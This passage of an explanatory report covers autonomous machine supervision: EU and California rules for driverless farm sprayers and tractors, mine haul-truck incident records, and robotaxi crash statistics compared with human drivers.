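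Operators need some work to stay alert. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people helped automated vehicles past road works and were more satisfied when handling two requests at once than when handling one. The paper concludes that parallel requests are feasible, limited mainly by how long vehicles can wait and how many missed requests are acceptable. On a farm, reading yesterday's log sample is a good task for quiet periods because the operator can stop at any moment. Mowing the verge is unsuitable because the operator can't hear an alert over the engine.

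*From One to Many* (2024) reports that people found a swarm harder to control when more of its robots were active, particularly over longer sessions, and that deactivating some of the robots made it easier. On a long shift, a farm with ten sprayers could park three of them for the last two hours, or change operators before then.

It is also better for two operators to share 20 sprayers than to take ten each. In the queueing model above, sharing cuts the average wait from 19 seconds to 7, because a request goes to whoever is free. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because each operator then has to remember what all 20 machines were doing. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes an interface that lets several operators control both the overall goal and individual robots. It was tested with 14 pairs of people,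 each pair running eight robots. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that an operator performed better with both kinds of control. On the farm, one operator could change the plan for a whole block while the other freed a single sprayer.

The farm should set its ratio of sprayers to operators by the busiest hour in its logs, such as a windy afternoon when every sprayer keeps stopping, and keep a second person on call for anything worse. Five sprayers per operator would be a cautious start. In the queueing model, that operator is busy 24% of the time, which leaves time for refills and the occasional walk into the orchard. The farm can add machines once its records show that requests rarely pass their deadlines.

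## What the law requires of limits, logs and supervision

A farm that has one operator supervise five driverless sprayers may be breaking the law even if the arrangement is safe. The European Union's new machinery law allows one person to supervise several driverless machines from a distance if the machines meet design rules on where they go, what they detect and what they record. California requires an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine in motion, and farms get around this mainly by keeping workers out of the field.

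EU machinery law applies mostly to manufacturers, who have to build safety into a machine before they sell it. But California's rule covers workplaces, so the farm has to comply with it.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation covers

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers can still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before that date, so driverless machines without the features the new regulation requires will remain in use for years.

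The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions work within its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". A supervisor remains responsible for it. This arrangement is close to bounded autonomy, since the safety functions work inside a set area without anyone watching the machine continuously.

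Annex III contains the detailed requirements. Section 1.2.1 covers control systems, and some of its duties apply only to machines that have at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour or logic and can work at different levels of autonomy.

| Duty in section 1.2.1 | Which machines | What it would mean for the sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| No actions beyond the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | It stays in its rows and does only its assigned job |
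| Data on safety-related decisions kept for one year | Self-evolving | The monitor's refusals beside the footpath stay on file |
| Correction possible at all times, to keep the machine safe | Self-evolving | Somebody can always correct unsafe behaviour |
| No changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard | All | Neither the operator nor the software can raise the speed to a dangerous level |
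| Log of interventions and safety software versions kept for five years after each upload | All | A monitor update from March 2027 stays in the log until March 2032 |

The duty on settings gives the manufacturer a good deal of control over what the farm can change. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine must prevent hazardous changes to them, including changes it would make itself while learning. A farm could still tighten the wind limit or reorder the rows, but it couldn't widen a limit to a hazardous level, even if two people approved the change.

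"Intervention" in the five-year duty seems to mean a change to the machine's software or configuration, because the word has that meaning in a neighbouring section on tampering. It probably doesn't cover an operator stopping the sprayer for a fallen branch. The different retention periods could also hinder accident investigations. After three years, the log would still show which version of the monitor was running, but the manufacturer could lawfully have deleted the record of the monitor's decisions.

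### Records for inspectors

The one-year duty covers only a small part of a decision log: decisions by software that performs a safety function. Record 2,418, in which the monitor kept the valve shut because of the wind, probably qualifies if the wind check protects people on the footpath. A record of a wrongly skipped tree doesn't qualify, so a manufacturer could comply in full and still leave the farm with no record of the sprayer's most common mistakes.

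Keeping the text records for a year is easy, but the law is less clear about images. If the pictures that the safety software relied on count as data on its decisions, the farm can't follow the earlier suggestion to thin them after two weeks.

The Regulation also requires the machine to keep the data "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This requirement gives no right of access to the operator, an injured walker or an insurer, and nobody has to read the data unless an authority asks. This is the biggest gap between the Regulation and bounded autonomy, which depends on regular review. "Exclusively" might prevent the farm from using that data set for anything else, though it's hard to see why lawmakers would want that. The farm can avoid the question by keeping a separate decision log for its own reviews.

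### Supervision from a distance

Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, "where relevant", a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. The section sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. Under another section, manufacturers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is a reason not to have a supervisor watch one sprayer all day.

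The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. This allows sending the sprayer back to the yard, but not changing its spraying threshold through the supervisory function. It's less clear whether the supervisor may tell it to skip the rest of a blocked row and carry on with the next. The machine's own control system must keep performing the safety functions while it carries out a remote order, so a supervisor can't use such an order to override the monitor.

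These orders may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. A camera presumably counts as indirect sight. Under thick canopy, where video often fails, somebody would have to walk out to restart the sprayer. Read literally, the condition would also block a remote stop when the video fails, which the drafters can't have intended.

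A lost radio link is a bigger problem. The fallback suggested earlier was for the sprayer to finish its row and return to the yard. If losing the link makes the supervisory function inactive, the sprayer would instead have to stop where it is, several times a day on many farms. The Regulation defines the supervisory function as "non permanent" surveillance, which might allow a short gap, but it doesn't state how long. A farm with poor coverage should get the manufacturer's answer on how long a gap is allowed, in writing, before buying.

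### Fences, people and spray

Section 3.3.3 gives manufacturers two ways to protect people from a moving autonomous machine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone whose edge has guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both.

A geofence alone is unlikely to count as an enclosed zone, because it confines the sprayer without keeping people out. The Regulation defines a guard as a physical barrier, and a protective device as something other than a guard that reduces the risk, such as a sensor that stops the machine when a person crosses the edge of the zone. An orchard with an open footpath has neither on that side, so the sprayer would need to detect people and animals, such as a neighbour's dog.

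Annex III protects the environment only from machines that apply pesticides and similar products. Manufacturers of those machines must assess the risk of accidental contamination. They must also design them to deposit the product on the target, minimise losses elsewhere, and prevent drift and any losses while spraying is switched off. These rules cover a stream beside an orchard, which the ISO standard for farm machines leaves out, but they don't apply to a mechanical weeder that destroys a protected orchid.

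### Frozen models and tractors

Neither the Regulation's general definitions nor those in Annex III cover "self-evolving". The sprayer's foliage model learned from labelled pictures at the supplier's premises and doesn't change between updates. On a narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning in use is self-evolving, so the duties on movement space and decision data don't apply to the sprayer. On a broad reading, any behaviour that came from training is self-evolving, so they do apply.

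The same phrase helps determine which safety components must go through a special assessment procedure before sale, so manufacturers also have a financial stake in its meaning. Either way, the duties on supervision and on detecting people apply, and a cautious manufacturer would keep the decision data for a year.

The Regulation excludes farm and forestry tractors covered by a separate EU law, Regulation 167/2013, but it covers machinery mounted on them. The purpose-built orchard sprayer is probably ordinary machinery. A driverless tractor carrying a sprayer could come under both laws, one for the tractor and one for the spraying equipment. The manufacturer or the national authority would need to confirm whether a tractor with no driver's seat still falls under the tractor law.

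### What changed in July 2026

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties were due to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery, such as a camera system that stops the sprayer when it detects a walker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, instead moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements, because the laws specific to those products are meant to contain equivalent ones.

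The European Commission must now add those requirements to Annex III by delegated act, which it can adopt without reopening the whole Regulation. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's relevant rules, including those on logs, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, authorities must presume that a manufacturer who follows the AI Act's official standards meets Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI. The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that the change to the Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework.

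The argument for the change is that two laws would otherwise have covered the same component. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine under another. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

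The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which is less trusting, argues in Social Europe that the change replaced clear duties with unwritten ones and left workers waiting until 2028. It points out that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection missing from the law. It also fears that lawmakers will narrow the term "safety component" until systems such as AI-supported emergency braking fall outside the high-risk category.

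The delay is less dramatic than the ETUC suggests, because the AI Act's duties for machinery hadn't started to apply. The Act's original timetable ended in August 2027, and the July amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. So the wait for machinery is about a year longer than planned, and it would have been the same without the move. Emergency braking also appears to remain covered for now, since the amended definition still includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

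The ETUC's stronger point is that lawmakers could have avoided duplication another way. For some other products, the same amendment lets the Commission limit individual AI Act duties where the product's own law protects people equally well. Lawmakers could have done the same for machinery and kept the Act's duties as the default. As things stand, a sprayer manufacturer can't know exactly what AI requirements a machine sold in 2029 will have to meet.

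### California's operator rule

California's section 3441(b) requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle if the controls are within reach. For machines that follow a furrow, the operator may walk alongside at no more than 2 mph (3.2 km/h), within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls. Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, traces the first version of the rule to about 1960 and the current wording to 1977. Federal workplace rules contain no such requirement.

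The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes the state's workplace rules. Cal/OSHA, where Berg was a deputy chief, enforces them.

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow farm machines to operate with no one aboard. The Board's *Amended Petition Decision* records that Cal/OSHA consulted experts and visited two sites before giving its advice. Cal/OSHA found too little research on the machines' safety, and the Board refused the petition in May 2019.

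### The Monarch trial

In January 2020, Cal/OSHA and Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, began discussing an experiment. After nineteen months of negotiation, Cal/OSHA granted a temporary variance, which is conditional permission to depart from a rule. Its 27 conditions, which resemble a set of operating limits, confined the trial to three named tractors, two vineyards and eight kinds of work, such as mowing and spraying. The tractors could travel at up to 3.1 mph (5 km/h), and could not cross public roads or drive themselves on one vineyard's slopes. Night work required lit warning signs.

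| Distance to a person | What the tractor had to do |
|---|---|
| 16 to 33 feet (5 to 10 m), in the direction of travel | Sound and show a warning |
| 7 to 16 feet (2 to 5 m), in any direction | Start braking |
| 7 feet (2 m) | Have come to a full stop before the person got this close |

The braking distances left less margin than they appear to. With the orchard sprayer's reaction time and brakes, a machine at this speed needs about 1.2 m to stop, and the table allows 9 feet, or 2.7 m. But a worker walking towards the machine would cover another 1.9 m while it stopped and end up inside the 7-foot limit. The tractor's brakes may have been better than the sprayer's, but only a test with people moving around the tractor would show whether the margin was enough.

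Monarch had to advance in stages. For the first 500 hours or one year, whichever took longer, a trained operator had to stay on board. During the second 500 hours, the operator could supervise from elsewhere on the site, but had to check the video at every alert and at least twice an hour. After an emergency stop, the operator had to speak to somebody beside the tractor before it moved again. These two stages together had to include work in every season. Monarch could advance only if its record was free of injuries, accidents, incidents and close calls. In the third stage, the operator no longer had to make the twice-hourly checks.

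The variance's record-keeping requirements were stricter than anything in section 3441(b). Monarch had to log close calls, which the variance defined as occasions when a person had to move quickly out of the way. It had to investigate them and report causes such as dust, poor light or an overloaded computer. It also had to report hours, distance, collision-avoidance incidents and replaced equipment, including upgrades to the AI computer.

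Monarch petitioned for a permanent exception in December 2021, while the trial was still under way. Its data covered 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. The detections averaged 69 an hour, and one worker walking past may account for many of them. By the rule of three, 590 hours without an injury are consistent with a true rate as high as one every 200 hours, or five a year for a tractor that works 1,000 hours. Cal/OSHA had also let Monarch count 500 hours from before the variance towards the stage with an operator on board, so most of the data probably provide little evidence about a tractor working alone.

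When Cal/OSHA staff visited in February 2022, they found that workers had been kept out of the test field. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to find out whether the tractor could avoid people, and advised the Board to refuse.

Staff at the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board disagreed with Cal/OSHA. In *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, Kernazitskas (2022) pointed out that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator with a laptop is "at the vehicular controls", and recommended an advisory committee. The Board sided with Cal/OSHA, called new rules premature and asked for updates on the trial. Monarch lost by one vote on 16 June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer.

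### From refusal to empty fields

In an August 2024 memo to the Board, Cal/OSHA changed its position and accepted driverless farm machines where no workers are present, reasoning that a field without employees isn't a workplace under its authority. Rice Farming reported that this allowed the use of orchard sprayers made by GUSS, a Fresno County company. One person watches up to eight sprayers on a laptop from a pickup truck at the side of the field. That person is also an employee, so the arrangement works only if the truck is outside the danger zone.

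Cal/OSHA also proposed limits on the weight, power and speed of autonomous machines. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Considering Autonomous Equipment for Agriculture* objected that commercial models travel at 8 to 12 mph and that farms in other states already use machines far beyond the proposed limits.

In November 2024 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board ordered the creation of an advisory committee on autonomous tractors, which its staff had wanted two years earlier. The Board's invitation to the first session, *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), listed a plan for collecting data first among the committee's tasks. The committee met three times in 2025 and found almost no injury figures for autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors.

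Staff then drew up four options, which Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service, described in late 2025. The Board could allow only light, low-powered and slow machines around people. It could require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing. It could require Cal/OSHA approval of every machine before commercial use and prompt reports of accidents and near misses. Or it could leave the rule unchanged. On 20 November, a day after Monarch filed notices to lay off 97 workers, the Board, according to AEM's *California Advocacy*, declined to vote and told the committee to look for a faster solution.

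Formal rulemaking hadn't begun by the end of August 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) checked every Board agenda since January and found no item on autonomous farm equipment. The committee hadn't met for a year, and staff had drafted regulatory options but hadn't published them. Monarch's variance was due to expire in August unless Cal/OSHA extended it. The operator rule still applied wherever employees were at work.

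Meanwhile, six driverless robots were treating vines with ultraviolet light at night near Hopland, and a person in the field was in charge of them. The county's agricultural commissioner thought this was consistent with the empty-field reading, but Cal/OSHA hadn't confirmed that view.

### The arguments over the rule

Farm groups argue mainly that driverless machines are safer. A driverless sprayer keeps people out of the chemical mist, and a tractor with no driver can roll over without crushing anyone in the seat. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told the Board that the rule was absurd because it applies only in agriculture, while similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roads. Little also said that such regulatory uncertainty exists nowhere else in the world. That is an exaggeration, because the EU's text also leaves a lot open.

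Manufacturers and investors worry more about delays. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that Cal/OSHA couldn't handle hundreds of applications if every machine needed approval. Connie Bowen, whose firm invests in farm technology, said that start-ups raising money every 18 months would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Monarch's nineteen months of negotiation support both concerns. The California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026) reports that farm groups and manufacturers took their case to the governor's office and legislative leaders in February 2026.

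Worker representatives want evidence first, and they want to help gather it. In 2022, two Board members with union ties criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trial. "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point," said the Board's chair, David Thomas, according to Agri-Pulse. Rob Carrion, who represented an operating engineers' union on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses. John Shutske, a safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, recommended geofences, design standards, a black box to record near misses, and a final review of models that work near people.

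Unions want data from Californian farms, and the rule only partly prevents companies from collecting it. Miiller describes an impasse, in which the rule forbids the operation that would produce the data. But Monarch had permission to run its tractors around workers, and its trial failed to produce the evidence because the workers weren't there. Other companies could record near misses with an operator on board, which the rule already allows, or apply for a variance, as the tractor company Agtonomy did in January 2025. Variances are slow, though, and by late 2025 only Monarch had been through the whole process. A standard variance with fixed stages, worker representatives and published near-miss data would get the evidence sooner than more case-by-case negotiation.

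### Checklist for the orchard sprayer

The EU column applies if the manufacturer places the sprayer on the market after 20 January 2027. The California column describes the law as of the end of August 2026.

| Check | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is it covered? | Probably, as machinery; get the manufacturer to confirm that it isn't a tractor | Yes, as self-propelled farm equipment |
| Can it run with nobody at the controls? | Yes, while its supervisory function is active | Only with no workers in the danger zone, or under a variance |
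| What if pruners arrive in row twelve? | The sprayer must detect them; close the row as well | Stop it, or put an operator at the controls |
| What protects walkers on the footpath? | Detection of people, and design against spray drift | Not section 3441(b), which protects workers; check pesticide and public safety law |
| What if the radio link drops? | Ask the manufacturer whether it may finish the row | Section 3441(b) has no rule on this |
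| Who may change the limits? | The farm, within the range the manufacturer has assessed as safe | The farm, though a variance may fix them |
| Which records are compulsory? | Software history for five years, and safety decisions for one year if the sprayer is "self-evolving" | None under section 3441(b); hours, stops and close calls would support a variance |

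## Comparing bounded autonomy with direct supervision and full autonomy

Nobody seems to have compared injuries from the same field robot under all three arrangements. Companies and researchers have instead compared driverless machines with ones that have a driver aboard, mostly in mines and on city streets. The driverless machines work in set areas and keep records, so they are fair examples of bounded autonomy. Using a driver aboard to represent direct supervision favors supervision, because the driver can feel the road and needs no radio link. Full autonomy has almost no track record. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that cars able to drive without human input in all conditions don't exist yet.

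With those gaps in mind, the arrangements compare roughly as follows:

| Measure | Direct supervision | Bounded autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per hour or kilometre | Depends on one person's attention | Low in the best-studied fleets | Unknown, since no fleet works this way |
| Work done | Ends when the person rests or the link drops | Long shifts, with stops at the limits | Potentially the most, including on unmapped ground |
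| Operator time | One person per machine | One person for about 25 mine trucks | None during the work |
| When the link fails | The machine has to stop | The fallback takes over, and restarting is risky | Nothing changes |
| Explaining an incident | A witness, plus any recordings | The log, the limits and the names of those who set them | Whatever the machine stored, if somebody looks |

### What each arrangement does best

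Direct supervision works best when something happens that nobody planned for, such as rain on a mine road. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, describes how truck drivers notice the rain, slow down and warn each other by radio. The sensors on driverless trucks don't detect a wet surface, so the trucks depend on traction control and on somebody setting a lower speed for that stretch. At one Australian mine, slides on wet roads made up 27% of the driverless trucks' incidents. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an alert, experienced driver would probably have adapted, although nobody has established that driverless trucks slide more often overall. Drivers also have this advantage only while they are paying attention.

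Bounded autonomy confines errors and records events, even those that people would rather not report. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way to a driverless truck at a mine intersection in Western Australia. The truck braked to a stop, and the light vehicle drove on, passing less than 10 metres away. The driver didn't report the near miss, but the truck's replays showed it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop and drove through deliberately. Mine managers who know about this habit can address it before a truck brakes on a wet road and slides.

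Full autonomy makes most sense where a robot has no communication link, no map and no time to wait for advice. A vehicle exploring the water under an ice shelf can't radio its operators, and they can't draw a boundary inside a cavity that nobody has surveyed. If it waited for advice at every unfamiliar shape, it would run out of power. The main risk is losing the vehicle, which its owners may accept. These conditions are a reason to drop the operating limits, but somebody should still review the vehicle's records if it comes back.

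### Driverless mine trucks

Driverless haul trucks have worked commercially since 2008. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a count of 1,070 worldwide in 2022, including 706 in Australia. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes, so little doubt remains that the trucks can do the work.

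These trucks run inside tight limits. A control system assigns each one a lane and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it. Crewed vehicles in the same area either carry a screen that shows the reserved stretches or travel with an escort vehicle that has one.

Western Australia's regulator publishes summaries of the incidents that mines report to it. Between January 2010 and May 2021, 53 of these incidents involved driverless trucks. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's reserved path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost traction on a wet road. The summaries show how incidents with driverless trucks happen, but nobody can calculate how often from them because they don't include driving hours. They also don't include a matching count for crewed trucks.

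One of the collisions happened on a night shift in 2014. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The turn was in the control system but wasn't marked on the ground. A crewed water cart was coming the other way, and its driver wasn't fully aware of the truck's path despite having a screen that displayed it. The truck detected the cart while travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The mine needed a better way of telling people about new routes before releasing them. A tighter geofence around the route would have made no difference, because the truck was following its assigned route.

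Recorded data helped explain a different accident, in July 2017. An empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane, then left its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and slid into an earth bank. The whole event took nine seconds. Engineers analysed the truck's data and found that it had operated as designed. The initial investigation suggested that somebody had watered the ramp too heavily. Without the data, the mine might have spent weeks looking for a brake fault instead of correcting the watering, which it could do that day.

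Public summaries are often less helpful. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that when driverless drill rigs hit other vehicles, the summaries typically didn't give the reason the obstacle detection had failed. The mine may have had a good log in each case, but other mines can't learn from the failure if they aren't told what caused it.

#### Are the trucks safer than drivers?

The mining company Rio Tinto counted about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its crewed sites. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents with driverless trucks at its Jimblebar mine than at its mines without them. Both comparisons are between different mines, and Rio Tinto's driverless sites are mostly Australian, so road design, local rules and training could account for some of the gap. The true gap could also be larger than the recorded one, since a driverless truck records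 its own emergency stops while a driver may not report one.

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, followed one mine as it switched from crewed to driverless trucks, rather than comparing different mines. They found a much smaller improvement. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, about a tenth fewer than the 968 for crewed trucks.

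The kinds of incident explain a good deal. Of the 566 incidents with crewed trucks, 136 were injuries to the driver, often to the back, neck or shoulders from hours of rough roads and heavy loading. Leaving those out lowers the crewed rate to

968 × (566 − 136) ÷ 566 ≈ 735 per million hours

which is below the driverless rate. The software wasn't clearly better at driving. Much of the benefit came from having nobody in the seat. That is a real benefit, but it wouldn't carry over to a machine that never had a driver aboard, such as a small weeding robot.

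These figures give the same weight to a truck that leaves its lane on an empty road and one that hits another vehicle. The mine's database listed many of the driverless incidents as "financial" rather than safety events, and they turned up only after a wider search. The rates are also inconsistent. The mine's combined rate never exceeded 858 in any year, which is impossible if the two fleets averaged 968 and 866 over the whole period. The widely quoted fall of about 90% in the mine's incident rate comes from the same yearly figures, so it may also be inaccurate.

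Two deaths in July 2026 show that taking the driver out of a haul truck removes the risk to that driver but doesn't protect people in smaller vehicles. MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026), an alert from the US mine safety agency, describes a collision between two haul trucks that killed one of the drivers. Nobody would have been in the cab of a driverless truck. RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) describes a collision in Queensland between a crewed haul truck and a light vehicle. The light vehicle's passenger died and the truck driver was unhurt. With driverless trucks, people in light vehicles would still depend on the trucks' operating limits, the detection systems and, above all, being kept apart from the trucks.

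Some mines keep driverless machines completely separate from people. At the Bagdad mine in Arizona, 33 driverless trucks were operating by August 2025, while seven crewed trucks stayed in their own area, according to a trade article by Pitts. Underground mines generally keep people out of the zones where driverless loaders work, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from those loaders. This record strongly supports separation, but it provides little evidence about how a loader would behave if somebody walked in front of it.

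Accidents that damage only machines still happen. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) relays a union's report that a driverless truck hit a shovel at a Chilean copper mine in August 2025 and that another had overturned the week before. The union, which often criticizes the mine's owner, reported no injuries.

#### What happens to the operators' time

Driverless trucks reduce the number of drivers a mine needs, but some of the work moves to other people. A crewed fleet of 25 trucks needs 25 drivers on each shift. One controller told researchers that a driverless fleet of that size had a single controller and one colleague, and described the work as relentless. An experienced trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that burn-out was common. Mines also need more specialists to maintain sensors and software, and the companies generally reported no redundancies.

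Semi-automated loaders need more attention because a person fills each bucket by remote control. At the NorthParkes mine in Australia, one person could run four loaders, but crews found that too tiring and settled on three. The loaders still get more done than crewed ones, by about 24% on one estimate, even though the remotely filled buckets hold a little less. They can keep working through blasting and shift changes.

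A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in May 2019 shows how supervision of several machines can fail. A trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-automated bulldozers from a remote station. The main screen showed four camera views from whichever dozer the trainee selected, with smaller views of the others at the side. According to excerpts from NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) in Haight and Burgess-Limerick's report, a crewed excavator moved into one dozer's working strip while the trainee was looking for a fault on another. The dozer reversed into the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving toward its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, when it lost traction and its control system registered a fault. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

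The mine had a rule against crewed machines in an active strip, but no collision avoidance system was working at the time. Preventing a collision therefore depended on the excavator's operator obeying the rule and the trainee watching the right screen. The dozer nominally had bounded autonomy, since it had a strip and a programmed task, but for collisions the arrangement amounted to direct supervision of three machines at once.

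### When the link comes back

Losing a link is usually safe for a mine truck, because it stops. The more serious trouble tends to come afterwards.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss that began when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Two driverless trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection and the system was keeping a safety bubble around those vehicles. Staff believed the trucks had lost their own connection and couldn't resume, so the mine sent two operators to drive them away by hand. When staff switched off the last of the disconnected vehicles, the bubble disappeared. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

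Every component had worked as designed. The trucks were in a temporary hold, which ends when its cause goes away, but both operators mistook it for a shutdown. Neither noticed the lights on each truck that indicated the difference.

Something similar happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. RSHQ's *Coal Periodical October 2023* (2023) records that an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab during a loss of communications. Communications resumed while the operator was returning to the cab, and a driverless truck began reversing towards the excavator. According to Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, the truck hit the excavator's arm before the operator could move it, but nobody was hurt. The chief inspector said the equipment had no defects, while a union safety representative called the incident a failure of safety systems.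 Both can be right, since the truck worked as designed and the design allowed it to move near a person on foot.

In another case, at the Christmas Creek iron ore mine in 2019, a truck reversed into a parked one after its Wi-Fi connection returned. The regulator, quoted by Fully Loaded, called it a slow-speed collision between driverless trucks.

The remedy is to keep the sprayer stopped after it loses its link until somebody confirms that the area is clear. This causes delays, particularly on a farm where the signal drops several times a day, so the farm could let the sprayer resume by itself after a gap of a few seconds and require confirmation after anything longer. A stop of ten minutes, unlike one of three seconds, gives somebody time to walk out to the sprayer, and they may well be standing beside it when it restarts.

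A direct supervisor can check the ground around the robot before restarting it, provided the camera covers that area. A fully autonomous robot keeps running when the link fails, so it doesn't need restarting, but people approaching it while the link is down have no way to tell it to wait.

### Driverless farm machines

Farm machines have far less safety evidence than mine trucks. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) profiles Quint Pottinger of Kentucky, who planted 2,000 acres (809 hectares) in spring 2026 with a retrofitted driverless tractor. At about 5:30 each morning, Pottinger texted the tractor's computer to wake it. By six he had checked the cameras and started the tractor, which planted until around midnight. Three years of drought had forced the family to cut spending on employees and equipment, and the system let them use a smaller tractor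 and an eight-row planter.

This is an impressive amount of work, since a single driver could hardly keep up an 18-hour day for a whole planting season. But the combine still has a driver at harvest.

One season on one farm is very weak evidence of safety, because the period is short and there is no comparison group, such as neighbouring farms with drivers. If the planter is 6 metres wide and travels at 8 km/h, planting 809 hectares takes about 170 hours, not counting turns and refills. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 57 hours, by the rule of three. Showing that a driverless tractor injures people less often than once in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without an injury, or about 1,800 farms like this one.

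Any safety benefit on such a farm probably comes mostly from the field being empty. Planting suits driverless machines because the ground is open and people have little reason to be there. The Monarch trial in California also kept workers out of the test field, so the machine's ability to avoid them went largely untested. An orchard with pickers, or a field crossed by a footpath, would be a harder test than 2,000 acres of maize.

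A row the planter missed is also obvious once the crop emerges, even if nobody read the log. By then it may be too late to replant without losing yield, so a farmer still has a reason to check the planter's data every evening.

### Robotaxis inside their service areas

Robotaxis drive among the public, which makes them a good test of driving software. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) in those cities without a human driver.

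| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that weren't the robotaxi's fault. The human rates come from police records. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because about a third of them go unreported. It also adjusted all the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a robotaxi that spends its time in busy central districts should be compared with people who drive there.

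The first row of the table is based on few events. A 95% reduction, with 55 fewer crashes than expected, means about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the true average were almost nine, three could still occur by chance. Nine would be a reduction of about 85%, so the conclusion that serious crashes fell sharply holds even though the exact percentage is uncertain.

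The IIHS comparison is independent of Waymo and more cautious. Its researchers took the crash reports companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant events, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That rate, 1.3 per million miles, was 68% below the human rate in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

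The results vary between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure is hard to compare with the IIHS one because IIHS included crashes that caused only damage and stopped at 2024, while Waymo adjusted for location. The IIHS method probably also makes the robotaxis look worse, because companies report nearly every crash while people fail to report around half, and even a light knock can break an expensive sensor.

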